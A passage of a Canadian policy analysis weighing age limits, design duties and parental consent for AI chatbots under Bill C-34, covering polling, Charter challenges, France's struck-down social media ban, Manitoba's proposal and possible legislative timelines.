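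**One option is to ban children from a chatbot until the company proves it safe.** Bill C-34 takes roughly this approach to social media. Government officials see the ban as an incentive for platforms to improve their designs before children return, according to Global News' *Canada’s social media ban for kids may narrow. Experts say that’s good*. A similar rule for chatbots would give companies a strong commercial reason to fix problems. It would also place the burden of proof on the companies, which know their products best.

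One dispute is whether the age limit should come before safety checks. MediaPolicy.ca describes the bill's approach as ban first and exempt later, and warns that the Commission may not be running when the age limit takes effect. The law professor Emily Laidlaw advised MPs to delay the age limit until the Commission can assess companies' safety plans. Geist would reverse the bill's order by putting safety standards in the Act and restricting young users' access to a platform only if it fails to meet them. He rejects the comparison between the age limit and taking an unsafe product off the market, because social media would stay available and everyone would have to prove their age.

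*Next steps for online safety in the UK*, by the British children's charity 5Rights Foundation, proposes a similar sequence, in which companies get a short deadline to change their services or keep children out. This seems fairer than an immediate ban, though children would keep using the faulty services until the deadline.

Any of these versions would need a test that a chatbot could pass. No company can prove that its model will never give a harmful reply, so "safe" would have to mean something like a low rate of harmful replies in independently run test conversations, including very long ones. The tester would have to repeat the tests after major updates, because these may change how the model behaves.

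### What would happen to the 14-year-old?

The table assumes that the girl obeys the rule and that the company follows it.

| Rule | Her homework | Her conversations at night | Who proves their age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age of 16 for all chatbots | Help ends, unless her school has its own tool | End | Everyone |
| Different behaviour for different ages | Help continues | Continue with a more cautious chatbot | Adults who want the full version |
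| Ban on products designed as companions | Help continues | Continue unchanged | Users of companion apps |
| Parental consent | Help continues if a parent agrees | Continue unchanged if a parent agrees | Everyone, plus the consenting parents |
| Ban until the company proves safety | Help ends until approval | End until approval, then resume with a safer chatbot | Everyone, at least until approval |

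A ban on companion apps fits her case worst because she has never used one, so the ban would not change her midnight conversations. Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT, was in the same position. Parliament could extend the ban to companion-like behaviour in any chatbot, but that would be a rule about design.

Parental consent does only a little better. The girl's mother would probably agree because her daughter uses ChatGPT for homework, and she might not know that her daughter also uses it at night. If the two linked their accounts, her mother could block ChatGPT after ten o'clock, and OpenAI might alert her if it detected serious distress. That would help if the girl can talk to her mother.

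A general minimum age would stop the conversations if she obeyed it, but she would also lose the homework help. Whether this would be good for her depends on what she did instead. She might talk to a friend or go to sleep, but she might also lie awake with the same thoughts and nobody to tell. The research doesn't show which is more likely.

Making chatbots behave differently for different ages addresses both uses most directly. The chatbot could still explain quadratic equations, and at night it could listen without claiming to love her, ask whether an adult knew how she felt, and suggest stopping after half an hour. But to notice that she was getting worse over several weeks, the company would have to analyse what she wrote. Geist argues that rules should focus on what a chatbot produces, because prompts are closer to search queries and private messages than to public posts. That would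 protect her privacy, but a chatbot that didn't track patterns across her messages might respond sensibly to each one and still miss her decline.

None of these rules would give the girl another person to talk to. Moore Hepburn told the committee that regulation should be part of a wider effort that also teaches young people about the online world and makes mental health services easier to get. As MediaPolicy.ca points out, education and mental health care are provincial matters, so Bill C-34 can do little about either. Other witnesses suggested a "boating license" for young people online, like the proof of competence Canada requires of motorboat drivers. The girl might learn what a chatbot is and why it agrees with her by earning one, but it would not make her less lonely.

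### Who wants what?

Manitoba's premier, Wab Kinew, is the best-known Canadian politician to promise a chatbot ban for children. Most organisations that have taken a position on Bill C-34 want safety duties for chatbots, and their arguments about an age limit mainly concern social media.

Geist proposes three measures. An AI transparency law would make companies disclose their safety policies, including their age limits and how they handle suicidal users and reports to police. A privacy law would cover what AI systems reveal about people as well as what they collect. Companies would also have an enforceable duty to act responsibly, which Parliament would design for chatbots. He thinks these measures would address many of the concerns, and that a ban would not address most of them. The main weakness of his plan, which the other proposals share, is that nobody has shown how well such duties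 protect children in practice.

McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy also prefers regulating design, and it urged ministers to do so after the Grok and Tumbler Ridge scandals.

Doctors use stronger language about the harm but ask for similar measures. When Bill C-34 appeared, the head of the Canadian Medical Association, Bolu Ogunyemi, called it "unacceptable" for foreign-owned platforms to profit at the expense of children's mental health, according to FIPA. In a white paper with SickKids, the Canadian Paediatric Society (2026) lists an independent regulator as its first recommendation and also calls for protections designed for children. Moore Hepburn wants MPs to pass the bill quickly. The bill sets no minimum age for chatbots, so support for it shows at most that doctors consider its chatbot duties better than nothing.

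Children First Canada is in a similar position. In April 2026 it joined other advocates and about a dozen children on Parliament Hill to ask for a law covering chatbots and video games, according to CFJC Today's *Child advocates call for online harms bill covering AI chatbots, gaming* (2026). Such a law would not have to bar anyone from using chatbots, and Bill C-34 covers them without doing so.

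In *The Safe Social Media Act falls short on kids' online safety*, the Canadian Bar Association asks MPs to amend the bill to protect children's distinct rights. Lawyers could use that principle to argue for either side, because children have rights both to protection from harm and to information.

OpenMedia is the clearest opponent of age limits. It told the committee that the government had added bans and age checks that its own expert panel never recommended, and asked for a duty of care towards all users, with a stronger one for the young. If MPs keep the age limit, OpenMedia wants no young person removed from a platform until the Commission has decided which practices would let the platform keep them. Its campaign page, *Fix Bill C-34*, argues that safety by design can meet the same goals without checking everyone's identity. The group campaigns for privacy and free expression, so it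 says more about the drawbacks of a ban than about the risks to children who use chatbots.

Chatbot companies have set different rules for minors. Anthropic excludes under-18s from Claude, Character.AI has withdrawn its main feature from them, and OpenAI combines parental consent with a restricted version for users it thinks are minors. Commercial interests probably influenced these rules, which don't show what law each company would support. OpenAI, for example, would lose many students if it also excluded under-18s.

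Young people have had the least say. The children on Parliament Hill came with campaigners and can't speak for everyone their age, and teenagers who secretly rely on chatbots are unlikely to attend press conferences. In *Canada’s Safe Social Media Act is a promising start*, UNICEF Canada welcomes the bill but asks how the government will consult young people. Consultation matters because the rule would govern what teenagers do alone, and they know things about their conversations with chatbots that their parents and critics of chatbot companies do not.

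### What do Canadians tell pollsters?

The best poll on this question is Leger's *Canadians' Opinions on a Social Media Ban for Children* (2026), which surveyed 1,848 adults online from 1 to 4 May 2026. It asked whether they supported or opposed "banning access to the following online tools for children under the age of 16", and listed social media and AI chatbots separately. For chatbots, 69% supported a ban, including 44% who strongly supported one, and 24% opposed it. Leger gave ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot as examples, so respondents were judging general assistants, for which the case for a ban is weakest.

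| Group | Support a chatbot ban for under-16s | Oppose it | Worry that it would limit access to useful tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 69% | 24% | 39% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 65% | 27% | 50% |
| Aged 55 and over | 74% | 20% | 30% |
| Children aged 16 or under at home | 69% | 28% | 52% |
| Quebec | 61% | 32% | 42% |
| Alberta | 75% | 18% | 34% |

Parents with children at home support a ban as much as other adults do, even though half of these parents worry about what children would lose. Of the three age groups in the poll, people aged 55 and over support a ban most, and they are probably the least likely to have a child who uses ChatGPT for homework.

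Leger also asked how old someone should be to use chatbots independently. The most common answer was 17 or older, at 40%, followed by 16, at 26%. Only 6% wanted no age restriction. For social media, 29% chose 17 or older, so Canadians appear more cautious about chatbots even though there is less evidence that they cause harm. The question was about independent use, so these answers don't rule out letting younger children use chatbots with an adult, as a strict ban would.

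Many people support a ban that they doubt would work. In the same poll, 69% favoured banning children from chatbots, but 60% were not confident that companies could check ages and enforce the rule effectively, so at least 29% of respondents held both views. They may see value in a rule that parents can point to, even if many children break it.

In a second survey, McGill researchers found that 83% of respondents wanted the same or similar rules for chatbots and social media. *Survey on Canadians’ Preference for Social Media Age Verification Policies* (Chan, Wood-MacLean and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,306 adults, surveyed online between 11 May and 4 June. For social media, 76% supported a full ban below a set age, 76% supported a temporary ban until platforms proved their products safe, and 84% supported age-appropriate design.

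Chan and colleagues conclude that Canadians prefer a safe experience for children to outright exclusion. One of the researchers, Taylor Owen, directs the McGill centre that campaigns for design rules. The figures are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it, because people rated each policy separately and could support all of them. MPs face a choice between banning children from chatbots and giving them a safer version, but respondents in neither survey had to choose between the two.

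An earlier poll on social media shows how much the question can affect the answer. The Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) reports that 75% of Canadians supported a full ban for under-16s. In the same survey of 4,005 adults, about 72% said that families, not governments, should regulate social media use, according to To Do Canada's *Most Canadians Back Social Media Ban for Under 16, New Survey Finds*. If everyone answered both questions, at least 47% held both views. Support for a chatbot ban could depend just as much on whether a pollster or minister presents it as helping parents or as making the decision for them.

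## Would an age limit on chatbots be constitutional, and could a province set one?

A law barring everyone under 16 from all chatbots would probably fail in court, because governments have narrower ways to protect children. A law barring them only from companion chatbots would have a much better chance of being upheld. A province could probably pass either kind of law, but it would have trouble enforcing one against a company with no presence in the province. No Canadian court has ruled on an age limit for chatbots or social media, so these are predictions.

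### Does freedom of expression cover a conversation with a machine?

Section 2(b) of the Charter gives everyone, including children, "freedom of thought, belief, opinion and expression". Courts treat almost anything that conveys meaning as expression, except violence and threats of violence. On 19 October 2026, the government tabled a Charter Statement in the House of Commons on how Bill C-34 may affect rights. The statement repeats this broad definition.

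Freedom of expression also covers seeking and receiving information. Law professors Geist (2026), in *Why the Government’s Plan for a Social Media Ban in Bill C-34 Is Unconstitutional*, and Laidlaw, in *Understanding Social Media Bans and Bill C34’s Proposed “Pause”*, agree on this, although they disagree about the bill's age limit for social media, which Laidlaw thinks a court would probably uphold.

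When the 14-year-old asks ChatGPT for help with homework or tells it at night that she is lonely, her messages are plainly expression, no matter who or what reads them. ChatGPT's replies are harder to classify. A machine has no Charter rights, and nobody wrote the replies in advance, so a government lawyer could argue that they convey no one's meaning. In Megan Garcia's case, an American judge declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

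That argument wouldn't save the law, because a ban would also stop the girl from writing and cut her off from information. An explanation of quadratic equations is as useful to her from a model as from a teacher. A court would very likely find that a ban limits section 2(b), and the government would then have to justify the limit.

### How would a court test the limit?

Section 1 of the Charter allows reasonable limits on rights if the government can show that they are "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society". Since *R. v. Oakes* in 1986, courts have asked four questions, and the government has to succeed on all of them:

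1. Is the law's aim pressing and substantial?
2. Is the limit rationally connected to that aim?
3. Does it impair the right as little as reasonably possible?
4. Do its benefits outweigh the harm it does?

The most useful precedent is *Irwin Toy v. Quebec*, in which the Supreme Court upheld Quebec's ban on advertising aimed at children under 13. As Laidlaw explains, the judges took children's vulnerability to manipulation seriously and did not insist on scientific proof. That would help a government with limited evidence on chatbots. But she points out that television advertising pushes messages at children, while social media lets them speak. A chatbot differs even more from a television commercial, because the child writes half of the conversation. The judges in *Irwin Toy* also split three to two.

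The scope of a ban matters, as two hypothetical laws illustrate. A general ban would stop under-16s from holding an account with any chatbot, while a companion ban would keep them only from products designed as companions, such as Character.AI, and not from ChatGPT.

Both would pass on their aim, since judges are unlikely to doubt that preventing self-harm and sexual exploitation among children is pressing. But the government would need to state the aim in those terms. If it said the aim was to keep children off chatbots, its justification for the ban would be circular, and courts are wary of that.

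The rational connection test is also fairly easy to meet, since the government only has to show that the limit could reasonably be expected to help. The companion ban easily meets it, because the alleged harms come from the relationship these products are designed to provide. The general ban probably meets it too. Australia's disappointing results with social media don't rule that out, because fewer children had accounts afterwards and a law can be rationally connected to its goal without working well.

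### Where is the general ban weakest?

The general ban would most likely fail the minimal impairment test. Laidlaw notes that a government need not choose the least restrictive measure, only one within a range of reasonable options. But a general ban meant to stop children from role-playing romances with chatbots would also stop them from getting help with algebra, and the government's own bill contains narrower tools, such as crisis referrals and design features for children. Ottawa would have to explain why it expected these untried measures to fail.

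The Supreme Court's tobacco decisions suggest how it might rule on an age limit for chatbots. In 1995, the court struck down a near-total ban on tobacco advertising, partly because the government had not shown that a partial ban would be less effective. Parliament then passed a narrower law, which the court upheld in 2007. Unlike tobacco, chatbots can help children with homework, so a total ban on children's accounts looks harder to defend than the advertising ban that failed.

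Nobody outside the companies has shown that safeguards hold up over months of conversation. The government could argue that children shouldn't have to wait to find out whether they do, and a court might agree. That argument would be much stronger if, after a few years of Bill C-34, the Commission had evidence that the safeguards were failing. A general ban might then be constitutional, though it probably wouldn't be today.

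The ban covers only accounts, which might also help the government. The girl would lose less because she could still ask ChatGPT about algebra without logging in, if OpenAI kept that option open. But she could also still tell it that she was lonely, which would make the ban less effective and weaken the government's case on that point.

A ban on companion chatbots would restrict much less than a general ban. A challenger would say that Parliament could instead have required companies to turn off romantic role-play for children. For an app that offers only simulated partners, the two rules would have nearly the same effect, so a judge may not object to the ban on that ground. A judge might object to the drafting if the ban used Bill C-34's broad definition, because it would then also cover ChatGPT and have the same problems as the general ban.

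In the final weighing of benefits against harms, Geist argues that the social media limit would certainly impose burdens, including age checks for adults, while its benefits are speculative. The argument is at least as strong against a general ban on chatbots. He may be too dismissive of the benefits, since a court would give great weight to preventing even a few deaths, but the government would need some reason to expect that result. Laidlaw is more optimistic about the social media limit, but she also expects a court to focus on doubts about effectiveness.

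The companion ban is easier to justify here because fewer adults use these products and the alleged harms are among the most serious. Its benefits could still be modest if teenagers confided in ChatGPT instead. A court would probably uphold the ban, though a judge could reasonably rule against it.

An exemption for chatbots that prove they are safe would make either law more likely to survive a constitutional challenge. Such an exemption is the main reason Laidlaw calls the social media rule a "pause" and thinks the rule is likely constitutional. Geist objects that the exemption won't exist when the rule takes effect. He expects challengers to ask a court to suspend the rule before then, arguing that people can't take back identity documents once they have handed them over.

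Parliament or a provincial legislature could avoid most of this by invoking section 33 of the Charter, the notwithstanding clause. It allows a law to operate despite section 2(b) for up to five years, after which legislators can invoke the clause again. By using it, they would openly admit that the law might violate children's rights.

### Privacy and equality

Section 8 of the Charter protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures by the state. It would probably matter less than the arguments about age checks suggest because, as Laidlaw notes, the Charter doesn't specifically protect privacy outside that context. A private company's demand for a selfie is not obviously a search, though the question is harder if a statute requires the selfie. Section 8 would apply more clearly if a regulator demanded to read a child's conversations. Otherwise, privacy would mostly matter when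 a court finally weighed the law's benefits against its harms.

Section 15 lists age as a ground of discrimination, but courts accept many age limits because legislators need some way to account for immaturity. In a 2009 case from Manitoba, the Supreme Court upheld a law that treated under-16s differently from older teenagers when they refused medical treatment, largely because it required judges to consider each child's maturity. A flat ban on chatbots would include no such assessment. Section 15 might also help a disabled child who relied on a chatbot to read or write, or adults whose age is misjudged more often by face estimation because of their ethnic background.

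### The government's Charter Statement

The justice minister has to prepare a Charter Statement for every government bill. The statement presents the government's side and is not a legal opinion. The one for Bill C-34 appeared more than four months after the bill, two days before the House was due to take up the bill at second reading.

In the statement, the government accepts that the minimum age for social media could engage freedom of expression, and that the bill may also affect privacy and equality. According to paNOW's *Social media ban for under-16s consistent with Charter, government says* (2026), it defends the measure on these grounds:

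- the law already sets ages for activities such as voting and driving;
- there is considerable evidence that social media poses risks to young people;
- what a child posts may spread virally, be impossible to remove and attract groomers or bullies;
- young people could still browse without an account;
- the Commission could exempt platforms with adequate safeguards.

The comparison with driving is weak because nobody has a Charter right to drive. The argument about posting is much better, but it applies poorly to chatbots because a conversation with ChatGPT doesn't go viral and no stranger can use it to find the child. A government defending a chatbot ban would have to rely on the statement's other concerns, such as compulsive use and harmful content, for which the evidence on chatbots is thinner.

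Geist (2026) complains in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill* that the government cites no studies, case law or foreign experience. He also argues that the government concedes that something less than a ban can deal with the risks when it points to safeguards that would earn an exemption. This argument proves less than he claims, because the government could answer that the ban gives companies their reason to adopt those safeguards.

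The statement seems to contain little new about the chatbot duties. Geist reports that, apart from its assessment of the age limit and age checks, most of it repeats the statement for the failed Online Harms Act. That act dealt with social media, so the repeated reasoning is unlikely to resolve whether a chatbot's replies count as expression.

Those duties could face a separate Charter challenge, since they affect what adults, as well as children, can read. The Canadian Constitution Foundation's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, Explained* predicts that companies afraid of fines will produce "sanitized responses" on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The Charter binds governments, not companies, so a user couldn't sue OpenAI under it for an evasive answer. If she challenged the law instead, she would have to show that it had caused the evasion.

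The bill could forbid companies from unjustifiably limiting expression while they carry out their duties. Brussières McNicoll, a critic of the bill quoted in National Magazine, prefers this to the existing wording for social media, which says only that the duties don't require such limits. Miller considers the bill's existing guarantees for expression sufficient, according to Noovo Info's *Ottawa pourrait finalement modifier le projet de loi sur la sécurité numérique* (2026).

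The chatbot duties should still be easier to justify than a ban, because they let the girl keep writing and getting answers on most subjects.

### Why did France's social media ban fail?

On 14 August 2026 France's Constitutional Council struck down a ban on social media for children under 15 before it could take effect. Opposition deputies had referred the law to the council days after Parliament adopted it. The ruling is the closest any top court has come to the Canadian question, although the case did not involve chatbots.

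In its *Décision n° 2026-911 DC du 14 août 2026*, France's Conseil constitutionnel accepted that protecting children from addiction, isolation, pornography, harassment and fraud could justify limiting their access, but it objected to how the law did this.

The ban covered almost any platform where users could connect and share content, regardless of its features, dangers or protections. Parliament had exempted online encyclopedias, educational directories and some software-sharing sites, but the ban still covered mutual-aid forums, social online games and networks created for school activities. It could therefore apply to services that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

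The council also found that the law took no account of a child's maturity or family circumstances. Parents could not lift or narrow the ban, even if they knew the risks and thought access was in the child's interest. For these reasons the council held that the ban was not suitable, necessary or proportionate.

Its remaining objection was about privacy. Keeping out under-15s meant adults had to prove their age too, and Parliament had set no conditions or limits on how they would do it.

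A committee of the French Sénat had already warned that a blanket ban risked being unconstitutional and failed to respect parental authority. President Emmanuel Macron has told the prime minister to rewrite the law, and the government is aiming for spring 2027.

### Would the French reasoning apply in Canada?

The French ruling doesn't bind Canadian courts, but Geist (2026), in *Thanks For Joining the Movement*, is right that the French test closely resembles the later steps of *Oakes*. He thinks Bill C-34 is open to the same objections and is worse in one respect, because the council can review a French law before anyone has to obey it, while a Canadian challenge might succeed only after millions of people had shown their documents. Ottawa could reduce that risk by asking the Supreme Court for an advisory opinion (a reference) before the limit took effect.

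The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Canadian bill. Its age limit would apply only to services that cabinet named, and safer ones could be exempt. The French law made no distinction of this kind. The Canadian bill also contains privacy rules for age checks, whereas the French Parliament had written none. Laidlaw thinks the Canadian rules should go further. The objection about parents applies more directly, since Bill C-34 does not let parents give a child permission to use a restricted service.

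A general ban on chatbots would be much more like the French law. It would apply equally to a maths tutor and a simulated boyfriend, and to cautious and reckless companies. Letting parents consent would address one French objection. In Canada, parental consent would matter mainly as a less restrictive alternative, because the Charter doesn't mention parental authority. Some Supreme Court judges, however, have said that the right to liberty protects it.

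### What has Manitoba proposed?

Manitoba's plan resembles the general ban. Premier Wab Kinew told a party fundraiser on 25 April 2026 that the province would bar children from social media accounts and AI chatbots. He did not give an age or explain how the province would have jurisdiction over foreign platforms, according to CP24's *Social media ban for children to roll out, Manitoba premier says*. Two days later, *Manitoba to ban social media, chatbots for kids* (Osman, 2026) reported that he still hadn't named an age.

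On 28 April, Kinew promised reporters legislation "as soon as possible" and said that only companies would face fines, "probably some numbers with b's in them". CTV News described the ban as covering youth "16 and under", which would be a year stricter than Bill C-34's limit for social media. Kinew's education minister, Tracy Schmidt, was more cautious. She called it "very early days" and said the province could start with classrooms.

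Kinew justified including chatbots by saying there is "really no difference between AI and social media" in the technology. Both use machine learning, but a court would care more about how each product affects children, and the evidence on that differs a good deal between the two.

As of early December 2026, Manitoba does not appear to have introduced a bill to carry out the plan. The legislature was due to sit for four weeks after the announcement and then return at the end of September.

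Other provinces have concentrated on social media. Ontario's education minister said in April that the province was considering restricting it for children below a certain age. Saskatchewan's premier, Scott Moe, planned to survey families but thought a national rule would work better. In Quebec, an all-party committee recommended in 2025 requiring a parent's consent for children under 14 to have a social media account.

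Kinew's position may have had more support in federal politics than early reports suggested. In May, the Centre for Free Expression (2026) wrote that the national Liberal Party was also keen to ban young people from "all AI chatbots", although Narcity had described the party's April resolution as being about social media.

### What could a province do on its own?

The Constitution divides lawmaking power between Parliament and the provinces. Provinces control education and "property and civil rights", which includes most contracts, consumer protection and local business. Parliament controls criminal law, telecommunications and trade across provincial borders. Neither list includes chatbots, so a court would look at what an age-limit law mainly does and decide which subject it falls under.

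Schools are the easiest place for a province to start. It can keep chatbots off school networks and devices, or allow only tools it has approved, without OpenAI's cooperation. But this would do nothing about the conversations children have outside school, such as late at night, which are the ones that worry people.

A provincial consumer protection law that forbade companies to offer companion chatbots to children, or to use manipulative techniques on them, would probably be within the province's powers. The advertising ban in *Irwin Toy* was a provincial consumer law, and the Supreme Court rejected the claim that it invaded federal power over broadcasting, because it regulated advertisers and not television stations.

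Contract law is a weaker tool for a province. A user accepts a contract when she opens an account, and a province could make that contract invalid for under-16s unless a parent agreed. But if the account is free, this would change little, because she could keep using the chatbot without a valid contract. It could matter more for paid subscriptions, or where a company relied on its terms to defend against a lawsuit. In 2017 the Supreme Court let a British Columbia woman sue Facebook in her own province even though its terms required disputes to be heard in California.

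Quebec's privacy law already bars businesses, with limited exceptions, from collecting personal information from a child under 14 without a parent's consent. A company that followed this rule strictly would need a parent's permission before a 12-year-old could share personal information with its chatbot, though the rule doesn't set a minimum age for using one.

Passing Bill C-34 would not necessarily prevent a province from setting a stricter age limit. Federal law prevails when it conflicts with provincial law, but a stricter provincial rule does not always create a conflict. In 2005 the Supreme Court let Saskatchewan ban tobacco displays that federal law allowed, because shopkeepers could obey both laws by hiding the cigarettes. A chatbot company could likewise obey both the federal law and a stricter Manitoba law by excluding children in Manitoba. To show a conflict, the company would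 have to argue that Parliament positively intended children to have access, and the bill contains no clear statement of that intent.

### Why are foreign companies harder to reach?

A provincial law has to concern matters within the province. OpenAI probably has enough of a connection to Manitoba for a Manitoba law to apply to it, because it serves thousands of users there. Collecting a fine would be harder if a company had no office or assets in Canada. The province would need help from a foreign court, and American courts generally refuse to enforce other governments' penalties.

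Court orders can be similarly hard to enforce abroad. Laidlaw gives the example of *Equustek*, in which the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove search results. A California court then held the order unenforceable in the United States. The federal government would face this problem too.

The size of Kinew's proposed fines might add to the constitutional problem. The federal government explains in its Charter Statement that a fine out of proportion to its regulatory purpose can count as punishment, which triggers the Charter's protections for people charged with offences. A company facing a billion-dollar penalty from Manitoba, a province of about 1.5 million people, would likely argue that the fine is punishment.

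Blocking a website that doesn't comply would be more direct, but Laidlaw regards it as a last resort because of its effect on free expression. Provinces may also lack the power to order it. Quebec used its consumer protection law to make internet providers block unlicensed gambling sites, but the province's courts struck the rule down because telecommunications are a federal responsibility.

The effect of a provincial limit would therefore depend largely on whether companies chose to comply. Those with Canadian offices and paying customers have reasons to, but a company could also decide that Manitoba was too small a market to justify the expense and withdraw, leaving adults there without the service too. An offshore companion app with no staff or bank account in Canada could ignore the province.

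## What would have to happen before an age limit on chatbots applied in Canada?

Parliament would almost certainly have to vote for an age limit. The fastest way would be to add it to Bill C-34 before the bill passes, but nobody appears to have publicly proposed that. Even if MPs added it early in 2027, the limit would probably not keep any child off a chatbot before 2028.

### Where is Bill C-34 now?

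The House of Commons debated the bill over three days in October 2026 and sent it to the heritage committee, which began hearing witnesses in mid-November. Miller appeared on 1 December. As of 5 December one day of testimony remained, and the committee expected to start on amendments in the new year. The bill would then have to pass its remaining Commons stages and the Senate.

The committee had already spent about a year studying how social media affects children. According to *The Wrong Ban* (Geist, 2026), its June 2026 report made 13 recommendations. The committee wanted the law to cover chatbots and to ban targeted advertising to children, but it did not recommend an age limit for social media. The government chose an age limit for social media and did not ban targeted advertising to children. MPs who hesitated over an age limit for social media, where the evidence of harm is stronger,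 seem unlikely to propose one for chatbots on their own.

### What do the parties want?

Liberal MPs support the bill but describe its age limit for social media differently. In the October debate, Kevin Lamoureux called it a ban, while Michael Coteau said "we are not going to be able to just ban social media", according to Geist.

The Conservatives have concentrated on free expression. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Government open to amending digital safety bill* that they questioned Miller about censorship at the committee. They also want a narrower definition of hateful content, taken from criminal law. Collins reported that in October the Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois called for more transparency about the new regulator. Neither party is reported to have asked for a minimum age for chatbots. Such a demand would be awkward for the Conservatives, who have criticised the age checks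 already in the bill.

The Liberals have a majority, so they can pass the bill without opposition votes and defeat any amendment they dislike. Miller told reporters that he would consider "reasonable" amendments, but MediaPolicy.ca doubts that he means much by this and expects the Liberals to defeat several Conservative proposals.

A chatbot age limit therefore depends mostly on Miller. He rejected one in June "at this time", though he also said that "a part of my brain" agreed with people who wanted a full social media ban for children, according to paNOW. He could reconsider, as he has with gaming platforms. The government had left them out of the bill in June, partly because regulating them would intrude on private messages, but by December he was thinking of adding them. Adding them wouldn't necessarily mean setting a minimum age for them, though.

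### How long would each federal route take?

The dates below assume that Bill C-34 becomes law in June 2027, which is only a guess. They also rely on officials' June 2026 estimates, reported in a Canadian Press story that FIPA republished. Officials expected cabinet to take six to eight months after the bill passed to name the services it covers, and the regulator to take about 18 months to get started.

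| Route | Who would have to agree | When a limit might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Amend Bill C-34 | Both chambers, and probably cabinet | Early 2028, or 2029 if it waits for the Commission |
| Commission regulations | The Commission, and the courts if a company sued | 2029 or later, if the Act allows it at all |
| Ministerial review | The minister, then both chambers | About 2033, unless the minister starts early |
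| A new bill | Both chambers | One to two years after a minister introduces it |

DLA Piper (2026) expected a longer wait than the officials did. It expected the changes to be several years away even if Parliament passed the bill quickly, because so much depends on regulations that nobody has written.

### Amending the bill

MPs could pass a short amendment giving cabinet the same power to name chatbots that section 27 gives it for social media. Cabinet could then name Character.AI and leave out ChatGPT. This would avoid much of the difficulty of defining a companion chatbot in the Act, but it would let ministers decide which products children could use. MPs would also need to copy the privacy conditions for age checks and decide whether a company could earn an exemption.

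A committee can't normally amend a bill beyond the scope the House approved at second reading, which could block an amendment adding an age limit on chatbots. Supporters could point out that the bill already regulates chatbots and requires age checks for pornography on them. Opponents could answer that the House had approved a minimum age only for social media. The supporters seem to have the better argument, but the committee chair would rule first on whether the amendment was within scope.

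Senators could make the same change later. At least one of them, Julie Miville-Dechêne, has worked for years to keep children away from online pornography. The day after Miller introduced the bill, she asked the government's representative how long Canadians would have to wait for its protections, according to the Senate of Canada's *Protecting Youth from Exposure to Online Pornography* (2026). But the Commons would have to accept any Senate amendment, so the Liberal majority there would still decide.

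MPs could instead try to amend Solomon's privacy bill, where the idea began. The scope rule would be a bigger problem there, because that bill governs personal information. A rule requiring a parent's consent before a company collects a child's conversations might fit within the bill's scope, but a ban on children's accounts probably would not.

### Using the Commission's regulations

The Commission probably could not bar under-16s from chatbots under the bill's current wording, though it could require design features that came close to an age limit. Cabinet can bring new kinds of online service under the Act, but it could not use this power to set an age limit on chatbots, because the bill defines those services to exclude chatbots and sets no minimum age of 16 for them.

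If the Commission tried anyway, the required consultations could take months rather than years. The bill, as published by the House of Commons, sets no minimum period for public comments and doesn't require a second publication if the draft changes. The Commission could also reject the Privacy Commissioner's advice, as long as it explained why. A court challenge could easily take longer, and a company that expected to lose all its teenage users would have good reason to bring one.

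### Waiting for the review

The bill requires the minister to start a review of the Act within three years of the review section taking effect, and another every five years after that. Cabinet chooses when the section takes effect. If it chose early 2028, the minister could wait until early 2031 to start the first review. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a review, and the minister would have up to a year after finishing to give Parliament a report.

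The report could recommend an age limit for chatbots but could not create one. It doesn't have to discuss age limits, because the bill requires it to cover only how companies report dangerous users to the police. A separate review of the minimum age, on the same timetable, covers only social media.

Once the Commission exists, the minister could ask it for a report on children and chatbots at any time, and would have to table the report within 15 sitting days of receiving it. Cabinet could also order the Commission to hold hearings. Miller said he left chatbots out partly because they needed more study, and a report or hearings would be a sensible way to find out whether he was right. The Commission could base its report on companies' safety plans, which would give MPs evidence they don't have now.

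### Passing a new bill

A new bill would avoid the dispute over scope and let Parliament debate chatbots separately from social media, but it would have to go through every stage from the beginning. Bill C-34 took six months, including a summer break, to go from introduction to the last days of its committee hearings, and it has yet to reach the Senate. A one-clause bill might move faster, especially if the Commission were already running. Any MP or senator could introduce one, but it would have little chance of passing without the government's support.

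A new bill seems the most likely route to a general age limit. The government has a recent decision to defend, and it faces no organised demand for a chatbot amendment. A serious case of harm, or several years of poor safety plans, could change that.

### Could a ban start before exemptions are available?

For social media, the age limit could apply before the Commission is ready to grant exemptions, because cabinet can name the services covered before then. Based on officials' estimates, under-16s could be without their accounts for ten to twelve months before any company could apply for an exemption to restore them.

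The gap might be longer. Conservative MP Jacob Mantle told the House that, by the government's estimates, the regulator would need "between 12 and 18 months, or more" to start work. His colleague Tamara Kronis objected that nothing in the bill makes the supposedly temporary restrictions expire. The government has set aside $176 million over five years for the regulator, according to Collins, but the Commission still has to hire staff and write its rules.

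Geist (2026) argues in *The Exemption Illusion* that starting without the Commission would remove safeguards on age checks as well as the exemption. The Commission decides which age checks are adequate, and it must consult the Privacy Commissioner before it issues guidelines on them. Cabinet does not have to consult the Privacy Commissioner when it names the services. Millions of adults could therefore show their documents or faces before anyone had set a standard for the checks. Australia allowed about a year between passing its law and enforcing it, during which it ran a trial of age checks and published guidance for companies.

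A chairperson could act alone if cabinet appointed one early, so Geist goes too far when he says that no body could receive an exemption application in the meantime. His criticism of the timetable still mostly holds, because a chairperson with few staff would struggle to judge the safety of Instagram and TikTok.

The government has not said how it would close the gap. In June a spokesperson for Miller said the goal was to have the age restrictions in place when the law took effect. That suggests the government accepts the gap so that it can act quickly. It can argue that children would otherwise wait another year or more for any protection.

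Emily Laidlaw advised the heritage committee that the age limit should wait until the Commission can grant exemptions. Services that qualified for an exemption would then never have to check everyone's age, although pornography sites still would. Cabinet could follow her advice without an amendment, because it chooses when each part of the Act takes effect and which services the age limit covers. An amendment would prevent cabinet from changing its mind later. According to MediaPolicy.ca, Conservative MPs missed their chance to ask Miller's officials, who sat beside him at the committee, whether they had a plan.

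### What would the same order mean for chatbots?

If MPs copied the social media rule for chatbots without fixing its timing, a 14-year-old could lose access to ChatGPT for most of a school year before anyone had judged whether its version for teenagers was safe enough. OpenAI would have little reason to improve that version during that time, because it could not yet regain her as a user by doing so. If she had since registered as an adult, an exemption granted a year later would help her little unless she corrected her age.

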